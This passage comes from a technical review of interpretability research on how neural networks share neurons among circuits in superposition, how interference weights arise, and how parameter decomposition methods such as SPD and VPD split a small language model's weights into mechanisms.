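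The tie also holds in the larger network. Suppose each of the 100 features is set to 1 in turn and the outputs are recorded as the columns of a matrix. Every output passes through 50 neurons, so the matrix has rank at most 50. The correct matrix is the identity, and any matrix of rank at most 50 has a total squared error of at least 50 from it. The naive solution achieves this minimum. Without mixing or biases, sharing neurons therefore can't beat the naive solution on squared error when one feature is active at a time. This proof doesn't cover inputs with several active features, but training on such inputs gave the same result.

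### Training on the fourth power of the error

Lucius Bushnaq, a coauthor of the original paper, suggested changing the loss. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, preprint, July 7, 2026) does this and also removes the residual connection. The network has to output only $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of the 100 inputs. Each input is active with probability 0.02, so on average two are active at once.

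Trained on squared error, this network learned half the features and ignored the rest. Trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. The naive solution had 28 times the trained network's loss, and a stronger baseline, which also adds a constant to the outputs it would otherwise ignore, had 26 times. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly over the features.

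Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could read the sharing pattern from the input weights, which fall into two separate groups. For each feature, 5 to 7 neurons have a large positive weight, averaging 0.34, and the others have a weight near −0.02. They call the neurons with large weights the feature's codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so two features share about half a neuron on average.

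Having several neurons per feature limits the damage when features collide. If one feature is 1 and another is −1, a neuron in both codewords receives about 0.34 − 0.34 = 0 and stays off, but the positive feature usually has at least four other neurons.

An intervention supports this reading. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed the first feature's activations on the second feature's neurons. The second feature's output was always the largest. Which neurons are active therefore determines which output is largest, and their exact activations matter much less. The output weights are close to a scaled version of the input weights' pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them.

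This is good evidence that the network shares neurons, and the earlier explanation can't account for it because there is no mixing matrix. But the network computes the 100 functions only approximately. Its response to a positive input has a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, and the input also leaks into the other outputs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* proves a lower limit on this leakage for linear readouts in general. For 100 features and 50 neurons, the root-mean-square leak into the other outputs must be at least 10% of the correct output's response.

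At a slope of 0.81, an input of 1 thus leaks about 0.08 into each of 99 outputs. Together with the shortfall in the correct output, the squared errors add up to at least 0.69, compared with an average of 0.5 for the naive solution. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report uniformly low errors for individual features, but those errors don't include this leakage because they measured each output only when its own feature was positive. The fourth-power loss does include it, but gives small errors very little weight. By sharing neurons, the network never misses a feature entirely, but it makes many small errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how later layers use the outputs. A later layer with a threshold could remove errors of 0.08, but it would also remove real inputs of that size.

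### Trained codewords and designed ones

The learned weights resemble the sparse binary codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed for pairwise ANDs, although the task is different. To test how closely such a code describes the network, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced all its weights with values set by the trained codewords and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the pseudoinverse readout. The resulting loss was 1.13 times the trained network's.

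They then replaced the codewords too. Random codewords gave 1.90 times the trained loss. The loss was 1.12 times the trained loss when each codeword had exactly five neurons, every neuron was used equally often, and overlaps were as small as possible. So the particular codewords found in training don't seem to matter much, as long as overlaps are small and evenly spread.

The codewords also can't be much longer than five neurons without larger overlaps. If any two codewords may share at most one neuron, 50 neurons allow at most 122 codewords of length five, but only 81 of length six.

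The remaining difference between the designed and trained networks is in their exact weights, which are only partly explained. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, and this accounts for about two thirds of the variation among the large input weights. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted weights to a designed code in which every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, the weights varied almost as much.

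*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* provides a partly independent check on the role of the loss, using 400 small networks of up to 400 neurons each. Average leakage was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum under squared error, but within 0.02% of the minimum under a fourth-power loss. Random codes of the same shape also come within 0.05%, so leakage this low is not a remarkable achievement of training. A stricter measure is how many features can be present at once while each feature's presence is still guaranteed to be linearly readable. The fourth-power networks did better than untrained codes here, but their advantage shrank from 42% to 18% as the networks grew wider.

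### A dense solution for pairwise AND

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on the pairwise-AND task. The main experiments used 100 inputs, exactly three of which were 1, and 1,000 neurons. A linear readout had to recover the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs. The trained input weights took only two values, as in the sparse construction by Hänni and colleagues, but neither value was zero. A typical neuron gave about three quarters of the inputs a weight of 0.1 and the rest a weight of −0.25.

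For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes according to the weights they give to the two inputs. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their activations are:

| Class and its two weights | Neither input present | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁: 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
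| B₂: −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C: −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each class. Every neuron belongs to one of the four classes for every pair, so every neuron contributes to all 4,950 outputs. A sharing pattern that lists which ANDs use which neurons would therefore include every neuron for every AND, and we would learn nothing from it.

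Newgas argues that the dense solution has less noise than the sparse construction when few inputs are active. The argument is approximate and concerns very large networks. At the size of the experiment, the sparse construction wouldn't be sparse, since its formula (with natural logarithms) would connect each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs. A simpler explanation is that training included weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so favors spreading a computation over many neurons.

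A shortage of neurons can't fully explain the sharing, because the network didn't give each pair its own neuron even when it had 4,950 neurons. Circuits can therefore share neurons even in a layer with enough neurons to keep the circuits separate.

It is less clear how much of the sharing came from training. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, an earlier account of the experiment, describes a variant with random, frozen input weights in which only the readout was trained. Its loss was worse than with trained input weights, but only by a constant factor. This fits the proof by Hänni and colleagues that a wide random layer makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. Training improved the input weights, but every neuron already mixed inputs before training began.

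### What the networks that share have in common

Sharing can also arise under a loss that isn't a power of the error. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a small network to take a weighted sum of a few tokens and give each of them equal probability. The vocabulary had many more tokens than the residual stream had dimensions. The trained network represented each token by a sparse set of hidden neurons, much like the codewords for the ReLU task, and the output weights used exactly the same sets.

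A Bloom filter is a data structure that stores a set by marking a few positions for each member. It reports an item as a member if all the item's positions are marked, so it never misses a member but sometimes accepts a non-member. Gibson's network made the same kind of error, occasionally giving probability to an extra token when the real tokens had together activated all of its neurons. The explanation is incomplete, because the trained network's probabilities are more uniform than the proposed mechanism would produce.

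The losses in these experiments all penalized missing a feature completely more heavily than making small errors on many outputs. Raising the error to the fourth power does this directly. Newgas weighted the loss so that true ANDs, which are rare, counted as much in total as each of the two more common cases, in which only one input or neither is present. Gibson used KL divergence, which heavily penalizes giving almost no probability to a correct token. Plain squared error on the ReLU task doesn't add this kind of penalty, and training with it ignored half the features.

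Whether neurons are shared also depends on how sparse the inputs are. With 100 inputs, Newgas's network began to learn other solutions when about ten inputs were active at once, particularly if it had no more neurons than inputs. It then mostly added the two inputs of each pair or left its first-layer weights unchanged. In the experiments with mixing, networks trained with each feature active at least 20% of the time represented half the features with a single neuron each. The fourth-power network was trained at only one level of sparsity, so the level at which its solution breaks down is unknown.

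There is little evidence on how architecture affects sharing. All of these networks have one hidden layer, so they avoid the build-up of noise that made the hand-coded rotations fail. Sharing occurred in networks without a residual connection and in Gibson's network, which had one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found similarly even errors with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, but they didn't check whether that network used codewords. The errors were less even when they passed 100 features through a 50-dimensional embedding.

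### Few neurons without packing

Another toy experiment, from 2026, shows how a network can appear to pack many computations into a few neurons when it performs only one. The network receives a first name and a last name and must decide whether they form the name of one of eight famous athletes, such as Babe Ruth or Peyton Manning. The researchers first designed a solution with six shared neurons. Each neuron covers four athletes and is active if it receives one of their first names and one of their last names. Each athlete activates three neurons, so the network counts a name as famous if at least three are active. "Peyton Ruth" activates only two. The design needs few neurons even for long lists, for example 12 for 64 athletes.

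In a trained network with six neurons, only a couple worked this way. The others formed pairs that used subtraction. Each first name has a score and the matching last name has the opposite score, for example +1 for "Babe" and −1 for "Ruth", or +2 for "Peyton" and −2 for "Manning". The two scores cancel for a famous name, but "Peyton Ruth" gives 2 − 1 = 1. One neuron in each pair detects positive sums and the other detects negative sums, and both count against the name being famous.

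Two such neurons can memorise any number of athletes if no two athletes share a first or last name and all the scores are different. Networks with only two neurons also learned this solution, but they did so reliably only with a suitable starting point or other help.

The two neurons check whether two scores cancel, and they do this for every name. The input weights store what distinguishes the athletes. If we counted each athlete as a separate circuit, we would find eight circuits sharing two neurons and miss their common algorithm. The subtraction discards the athlete's identity, since every famous name gives zero. A network that had to recall each athlete's sport would need some other way to tell them apart. The researchers suggest that the design with shared neurons might then be more useful, but they did not train a network on that task.

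## Weights that arise only because features share dimensions

Researchers could read the fourth-power network's sharing pattern from its weights because every input had its own coordinate. In a language model, features are directions in the residual stream, so researchers have to calculate the connection between two features. If feature $j$ writes along a direction $d_j$ and feature $i$ in a later unit reads along $r_i$, the effective weight from $j$ to $i$ is $r_i\cdot d_j$. Researchers usually call this a virtual weight because no single parameter contains it.

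When features are in superposition, their directions overlap, so some virtual weights are nonzero although no computation needs them. These are interference weights.

### Three features in a plane

Suppose a network must copy three features to its output through a two-dimensional layer. Like the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, it outputs $\text{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. With zero bias and three unit vectors 120 degrees apart, the virtual weights are

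$$U=W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Features present | Before the ReLU | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, then 99% of the inputs with any features have exactly one, and the network copies those inputs correctly.

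The task needs only the diagonal weights of $U$. The six off-diagonal weights of −½ make no difference when one feature is present and cause errors when several are. Setting them to zero would make the network perfect, but $U$ would then be the identity matrix, which has rank 3, and directions in a plane can give $U$ a rank of at most 2. Someone who read $U$ as a circuit diagram would conclude that each feature inhibits the other two. A network whose task required feature 1 to inhibit feature 2 might contain the same −½.

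Positive overlaps are harder to filter out, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats them as the harmful kind. If five feature directions are spaced 72 degrees apart, each has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours, so a single feature also activates two wrong outputs. A bias of −0.31 removes both errors but lowers the correct output to 0.69. Making the vectors 1.2 times as long and the bias −0.45 restores the correct output to 1, but only for a feature whose value is 1.

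Overlap can also help. Suppose two features always occur together with equal values, and both are represented by the same vector of length $1/\sqrt2$. All four virtual weights are then ½, and the input (1, 1) correctly gives (1, 1). Half of each output comes from the other feature, so removing the off-diagonal weights would halve both outputs. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes this as constructive interference, in which each feature contributes to the reconstruction of another in proportion to their shared variance. The angle between two directions is therefore not enough to determine whether their overlap is harmful. For this reason, Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine the angles with statistics on how features are used, which also separates frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones.

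### Interference weights in toy models

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained the same kind of network with 20 dimensions and 100 features, each present 2% of the time. Elhage and colleagues had mainly used such networks to study storage, but Olah and colleagues treat each network as a set of very simple circuits that each copy one feature through a shared narrow layer. To find which entries of $U$ help the network, they set each one to zero in turn and measured the change in loss.

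The toy network's weights resemble those that *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported between SAE features and output tokens in a one-layer language model. Their histogram looks like the one for a feature that responds to Hebrew. The pattern across training runs is also similar. When Olah and colleagues plotted the weights from two runs against each other, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights were unrelated between runs.

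In the language model, useful and interference weights can also be the same size, as they are for a feature that responds to base64 text. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues trained a second network that passes 128 features through 16 dimensions and computes $\text{ReLU}(Ax-0.1)$ instead of copying its input. The matrix $A$ connects features only within eight groups of 16, and only about a tenth of the possible weights in each group are nonzero. The two kinds of weight overlapped in size, but the researchers found no settings that kept all the patterns they wanted when they trained to convergence. They describe the note as preliminary. Because they chose the settings to match the language model, the resemblance shows that superposition can produce these patterns but doesn't establish that it produced them in the language model.

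Another experiment suggests why a large weight can be meaningless. Olah and colleagues divided the features into two sets that never occur together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. As in Huang and Hahn's toy network, features that never occur together can overlap with little harm.

Interference weights can be defined in more than one way. Under one definition, interference is the trained weight minus an ideal weight, which is roughly the weight the network would learn without the narrow layer. Under another, a whole weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. If the ideal weight is 1 and the trained weight is 0.7, the interference is −0.3 under the first definition, but the weight counts as real under the second because removing it would raise the loss.

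Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply, because a model with 10 million features has up to 10¹⁴ weights between pairs of them. Olah and colleagues therefore tried indicators that are easier to compute, including a weight's size, its average effect, and how often the two features are active together.

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the second network but kept its first matrix frozen during training. They then trained a score for each virtual weight so that keeping only the highest-scoring weights would give a low loss at many cut-offs. These scores identified the weights in $A$ much better than the indicators that take little compute. Keeping only the highest-scoring weights also gave a lower loss than keeping them all.

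They also object to testing weights one at a time, because this misses joint effects. Suppose three active features feed into an output, one contributing +1 and the other two −1 each. The ReLU gives 0, and still gives 0 if either inhibiting weight is removed, so each of these weights looks useless when tested alone. Removing both changes the output to 1.

Olah and colleagues think interference weights may be the main obstacle to understanding a network from its weights as a whole. Even if the features were identified perfectly, the table of weights between them would mix weights that belong to circuits with interference weights. Olah and colleagues suggest, without being fully convinced, that alignment researchers could mostly ignore interference weights if they could identify them. These weights do affect the network, and one hypothesis is that they cause adversarial examples, which are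 inputs altered slightly to produce errors.

### A language model with 331 million virtual weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a trained transformer. The model has 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its single layer contains four attention heads and an MLP block with 1,024 neurons. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English and code.

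Their units are the input tokens and positions, 4,096 transcoder features in place of the MLP's neurons, and the score of each possible next token. Six families of virtual weights connect them:

- from tokens and positions directly to output scores
- from tokens and positions directly to transcoder features
- from transcoder features to output scores
- from tokens and positions through an attention head to output scores
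- from tokens and positions through an attention head to transcoder features
- between pairs of tokens or positions, determining how much one attends to the other

The model has no normalization, so its weight matrices completely determine each of these weights. Writing them all out takes 331 million numbers, over a hundred times the model's parameter count. The expanded version gives exactly the same predictions as the original model once the transcoder's error is added back.

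In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to the output score for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each weight. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the predicted probabilities. For a weight $w$ into the score of token $j$, it is

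$$\tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p_j$ is the predicted probability of token $j$. With $s=1$, a weight of 3 into a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.0000045. A weight of 1 into a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, over 20,000 times as much.

A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss from removing it. In the second case, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 if $j$ is the right token and lowers it by 0.21 if it isn't, so the weight is helpful only if $j$ is right more than 21% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so Turner and colleagues needed about a billion tokens to estimate the averages.

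The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful because "utions" is never the correct continuation. It does little damage because it is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The two most effective weights from "IN" are those to "T" and "E".

### How many weights are interference

Turner and colleagues count a weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so had a negative average. By this definition, roughly half of the weights are interference. The figure is imprecise because many averages are too close to zero to determine their sign, and because effectiveness varies continuously from weights that matter to those that don't.

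Harmful weights are common but weak. In the sample, the total benefit from helpful weights was 13 times the total damage from harmful ones. Many weights can also be removed cheaply:

| Least effective weights removed | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

For comparison, the intact model's loss is 4.94 nats per token lower than that of uniform guessing. Removing weights by size instead of by effectiveness does far more damage.

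The size of an individual weight is also an unreliable guide to whether it is helpful. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text lead to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights lead to Arabic script and are harmful. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves the Arabic tokens down the list but leaves other harmful weights near the top.

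In every family, the most effective weights are helpful, and the top one is at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample. The least effective weights do almost nothing. Among the weights in between, some are helpful and some are harmful, and only measuring their effect on the loss can distinguish them.

Even a perfect measure of helpfulness would not have made this model easy to interpret, because tens of millions of weights have a statistically clear benefit. If benefits simply added up, about 2.4% of the virtual weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit, but that is still 8 million weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem is the choice of units, since the same computation might need far fewer connections between other units, such as groups of tokens that share a language or part of speech.

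The "utions" example is convincing evidence of a large, harmful weight because both ends of the weight are tokens, so the evidence doesn't depend on the quality of the transcoder. The evidence that superposition causes the weight is less direct. Turner and colleagues argue that if training could adjust each virtual weight separately, nothing would push this weight to become large. A more direct test would be to train the same model with a wider residual stream and see whether such weights shrink. The results may also differ in larger models, and this model's loss was still falling when training stopped.

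### From a weight to a step in a circuit

Two circuits in one MLP block may appear connected because a feature in one has a large virtual weight to a feature in the other. Before counting this weight as a step in a circuit, we need evidence that the source feature is active on real inputs, that its effect reaches the output, and that the effect improves the prediction. Otherwise, a pattern of sharing inferred from the weights could include connections that no circuit uses.

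A single weight can also be misleading when another path cancels its effect. One transcoder feature in the tiny model activates on line breaks in code, but its strongest positive direct weights come from token positions. The positions also affect it through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. The feature's activation therefore depends mainly on attention, which detects code, and on negative direct weights from spaces and similar tokens, which keep the feature off until the line break.

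Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by describing one input at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues do this in *Circuit Tracing* with attribution graphs, which trace the steps of a model's computation on a chosen prompt. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was a main reason for studying such graphs. In the three-feature example, a graph for an input with only feature 1 would show a single connection, because the other two outputs are off. A graph for an input with both features 1 and 2 would correctly include the −½ weights between them, because those weights reduce the outputs on that input. But neither graph would reliably describe the model's computation on other inputs.

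Effectiveness and helpfulness average over a large dataset, which gives a more general description, but only for inputs like those in the dataset. If features 1 and 2 never occur together in the data, the weights between them look irrelevant, even though they would halve both outputs on an input that contained both features.

Taking the units from the weights instead of the activations doesn't remove the problem. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the parts that parameter decomposition finds, because those parts also communicate through the residual stream. Olah and colleagues add that superposed circuits may not sum the way they do in the packing constructions. Suppose, as in the example from Shi and colleagues, that a network stores two features in one number, $h=x_1-x_2$, and has to double both. If the features are never present together, a single weight of 2 on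 $h$ is enough. Adding a separate weight of 2 for each circuit would give 4, which is wrong for both. We could call the shared weight one mechanism, because both circuits use it for the same operation. Olah and colleagues find that less natural when the features' directions overlap only partly, as in their 128-feature network, because the circuits then share only part of each weight and need different values.

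## Splitting a language model's weights by which parts are needed together

In the example with three neurons, splitting the input matrix between the two circuits required knowing both circuits' inputs. Parameter decomposition methods use training to look for a useful split without that knowledge. They put weights in the same unit if the network needs them on the same inputs, and in different units otherwise.

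### Mechanisms as parts of the weights

A single long vector can hold all of a network's weights. Braun and colleagues proposed that the network's mechanisms are vectors with the same number of entries that add up to the full weight vector. A mechanism that stores the fact that the sky is blue might involve neurons in several layers, but it would still be one direction in the space of all weights. Changing the weights along that direction should change the output on prompts that depend on the fact, while removing the mechanism should make no difference on other prompts.

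The most developed version of the approach has four requirements:

1. The parts add up to the network's weights.
2. The network needs few of the parts on any one input.
3. On each input, removing the unneeded parts leaves the output unchanged, whether one removes all of them, some of them, or a fraction of each.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

Without the fourth requirement, the whole network could count as one part. Without the third, one could invent a separate part for every training example, built only to reproduce the network's output on that example, and add a last part to make the parts sum to the network's weights. Each example would then need just one part, but the parts would have nothing to do with how the network works. The third requirement excludes this because the other parts would spoil the output if left switched on.

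Any matrix can be written as a sum of other matrices, so the first requirement means little by itself. Together, the first and third requirements assume that mechanisms add linearly in the weights, so that some can be removed while the rest keep working. The packing constructions satisfy this assumption approximately. The network that doubles two features stored in one number satisfies it only if the shared weight counts as one mechanism.

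The approach also assumes that a network leaves many of its weights unused on a typical input. A weight vector goes unused when it is perpendicular to the current activations, or when it feeds a ReLU neuron that stays off.

### From copies of the network to rank-one pieces

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. Each of its parts is as large as the network, so 1,000 parts need 1,000 times the network's memory. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. It keeps the $k$ parts with the highest estimates and trains them to reproduce the output. A further penalty favors low-rank parts that involve few layers.

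APD recovered the intended parts in several toy models, including the 100-function network whose low loss later turned out to depend on its mixing matrix. But it worked only for a narrow range of settings. In particular, $k$ had to be close to the true number of active mechanisms, which nobody knows for a language model. Gradients can also poorly estimate the effect of removing a part.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), avoids these problems. It splits each matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

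$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads the activations along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ should be close to zero. A matrix may have more subcomponents than its rank, which allows for circuits in superposition. For a matrix from 768 dimensions to 3,072 neurons, a full-size part has 2.4 million entries, while the two vectors of a subcomponent have 3,840 in total.

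SPD also replaces $k$ and the gradient estimates with a trained function that predicts an importance value $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. These values limit how far the method may remove a subcomponent. It multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le1$$

If $g_c=1$, the mask is always 1, so the subcomponent stays. If $g_c=0$, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. The masked network should give the same output as the original for every choice of the $r_c$. SPD draws the $r_c$ at random, trains the masked network to match the original, and penalizes high importance values to avoid marking every subcomponent as needed.

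SPD recovered the known mechanisms in APD's toy models and in two harder ones that APD struggled with. It remained unclear whether SPD would work on a language model.

Bushnaq and colleagues took that step in 2026 with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It keeps SPD's masks but also searches for the most harmful ones, and it adds a penalty for subcomponents that the network needs often. For $N$ token positions, the full loss is

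$$\tfrac12L_{\text{worst}}+\tfrac12L_{\text{random}}+\frac{\beta_1}{N}\sum_c s_c+\frac{\beta_2}{N}\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c)+\beta_3L_\Delta$$

where $s_c=\sum_n|g_{c,n}|^p$ adds up the importance of subcomponent $c$ over all positions. The first two terms measure how far the output probabilities move under the most harmful masks found and under random masks. The third penalizes needing many subcomponents, the fourth penalizes needing the same one often, and the last keeps the remainder $\Delta$ small.

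The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 therefore contributes 0.01 at the start and 0.40 at the end, so the third term comes closer to counting the subcomponents that the network needs. VPD also treats $\Delta$ as unneeded on every input, so the network has to work with or without it.

### Two parts that cancel

The third requirement matters most when two parts cancel. In the network that recognised famous athletes, "Babe" might have a score of +1 and "Ruth" a score of −1, so the full name scores 0. If a decomposition has one part for each score, with masks $m_1$ and $m_2$, the sum on "Babe Ruth" is $m_1-m_2$, which should be 0.

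| Parts marked as needed | Squared error with all other parts removed | Average with random masks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Only "Babe" | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recognises Babe Ruth because the two scores cancel. A method that only tested removing all the unneeded parts together would wrongly treat both scores as unneeded. VPD also tests removing one part without the other, so it has to mark both as needed.

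The same rule can mark parts as needed even when their combined effect is unimportant. In the tiny language model with 331 million virtual weights, token positions affected one feature both directly and through attention, and the two effects nearly cancelled. If separate subcomponents carried these effects, the rule would count both as needed, although removing them together would change little.

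Grouping the two subcomponents into one larger part would solve this, since one could then remove the whole group. Bushnaq and colleagues do have a method for grouping subcomponents that the network tends to need at the same positions. Suppose a decomposition has $k$ parts, and two subcomponents are needed equally often. If $q$ is the share of positions needing one that also need the other, the method merges them when

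$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2k}{2}$$

$\alpha$ sets how strongly the method avoids large groups. With 10,000 parts and $\alpha=6.6$, it merges two parts if they are needed together at least half the time. But the merging happens after training, so VPD has already had to withstand the removal of each subcomponent separately.

### How hard to search for harmful removals

Random masks rarely come close to the worst case when there are thousands of subcomponents. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without searching for harmful masks, they could later make the output worse than random by removing certain supposedly unneeded subcomponents.

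A decomposition that passed a harder test would let researchers combine explanations of different prompts. If one set of parts suffices for the first prompt and another set for the second, the two sets together should handle both. If they don't, adding the second set could break the explanation of the first prompt, and researchers would have no reliable way to build an explanation of the whole network.

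But requiring a perfect score would rule out the correct answer for networks with packed circuits. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add noise of +0.01 or −0.01 at random. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a total of about 0.3. Removing every circuit whose noise is negative would raise the total to about 5. The test would therefore count the inactive circuits as needed, although the network only needs their noise to cancel.

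For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the same set of removals for every text in a batch. The noise differs from text to text, so a fixed set is less likely to exploit it, but can still expose a decomposition that fails in the same way on many texts. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but suggest requiring it for removals that a researcher might actually make, such as deleting the subcomponents for biology and checking that other subjects are unaffected. That standard is reasonable for editing a model, but meeting it doesn't show that a decomposition matches the network's own mechanisms.

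### Circuits that add up to one rank-one matrix

Limiting each subcomponent to rank one doesn't guarantee that it contains a single mechanism. In the ping pong construction, the weights can be split into eight columns or into 64 single entries, one for each circuit. Both splits consist of rank-one parts and need one part per input.

The frequency penalty is meant to break this tie. If each circuit is active on 1,000 of 64,000 positions, the network needs each column on 8,000 positions and each single entry on 1,000.

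| Split | Parts needed per position | Frequency penalty per position, before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 columns | 1 | 13.0 |
| 64 entries | 1 | 10.0 |

The penalty is lower for the 64 circuits, because cutting a part's frequency by a factor of eight lowers the logarithm by 3. Bushnaq and colleagues also argue from description length that common parts need to be specified more precisely than rare ones, because an error in a part does more total damage the more often the network uses it. They don't claim that this is the only possible measure of simplicity or the best one.

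The penalty leads to the correct split for columns. If later layers used all eight outputs of a column together, splitting the column would make all eight entries necessary on every input. That would make the penalty much larger, so the loss would be lower if the column stayed whole.

It works less well for rows. Suppose a subcomponent detects female names by reading eight perpendicular directions, one for each name, and always writes the same result. Only one name is present at a time, so splitting the detector into eight name-specific pieces doesn't increase the number of pieces needed, and the frequency penalty falls by 3 per position, as it did for the packed circuits. Grouping wouldn't reunite the pieces, since the network never needs them together. Defining units by joint use therefore gives no reason to keep a general rule in one piece when its cases never occur together. In practice,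 VPD doesn't always split this far. One of its subcomponents responds to many female names, possibly because the names don't have perpendicular directions.

The penalty also can't separate every pair of packed circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations had a positive component along the subcomponent's read direction and the other when that component was negative. Two rank-one pieces can separate the circuits if their inputs also differ in some other direction. But if the inputs are exact opposites, both circuits need the same weights, so no split of the matrix can separate them.

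### Results in a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. The model has four layers, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons per MLP block. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention layers and MLP blocks, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

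The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents and used 9,972, counting those with an average importance above one in a million. At a typical position, the network needed 205 of them, or between eight and nine per matrix. The number per layer ranged from 19 in the second to 92 in the last.

The next table shows how well the decomposition predicts text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

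| Masks, leaving out Δ | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With all its subcomponents on, the decomposition performs almost as well as the original model. Keeping only the ones it marks as needed raises the loss by 0.23. That is a fairly small rise for turning off so many subcomponents, but it undoes most of the benefit of the model's training compute, because small improvements late in training take a lot of compute. Random masks raise the loss less because they leave the subcomponents marked as unneeded on at half strength on average, so these must still contribute something together.

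The search for harmful removals gives a much less favorable result. This result is measured by the KL divergence from the original model's output probabilities, which is 0 if the outputs are identical.

| Steps of the search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search has therefore found removals that make the model far worse than uniform guessing, even though every subcomponent it removed was supposed to be at least partly dispensable. Some of this damage may come from the search exploiting noise, as in the example with 1,000 inactive circuits. The figures don't show how much, so they can't establish that combining the explanations of different prompts would work.

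### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, some of which wrote only to the output of one block and others to several layers. They replaced all four MLP blocks at once and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active units.

A VPD subcomponent isn't directly comparable to a transcoder feature, because VPD splits two matrices in each block and a transcoder feature may write to several layers. The comparison therefore used three counts: active units per matrix or transcoder, active units per reconstructed block, and active parameters. VPD had the better trade-off under all three.

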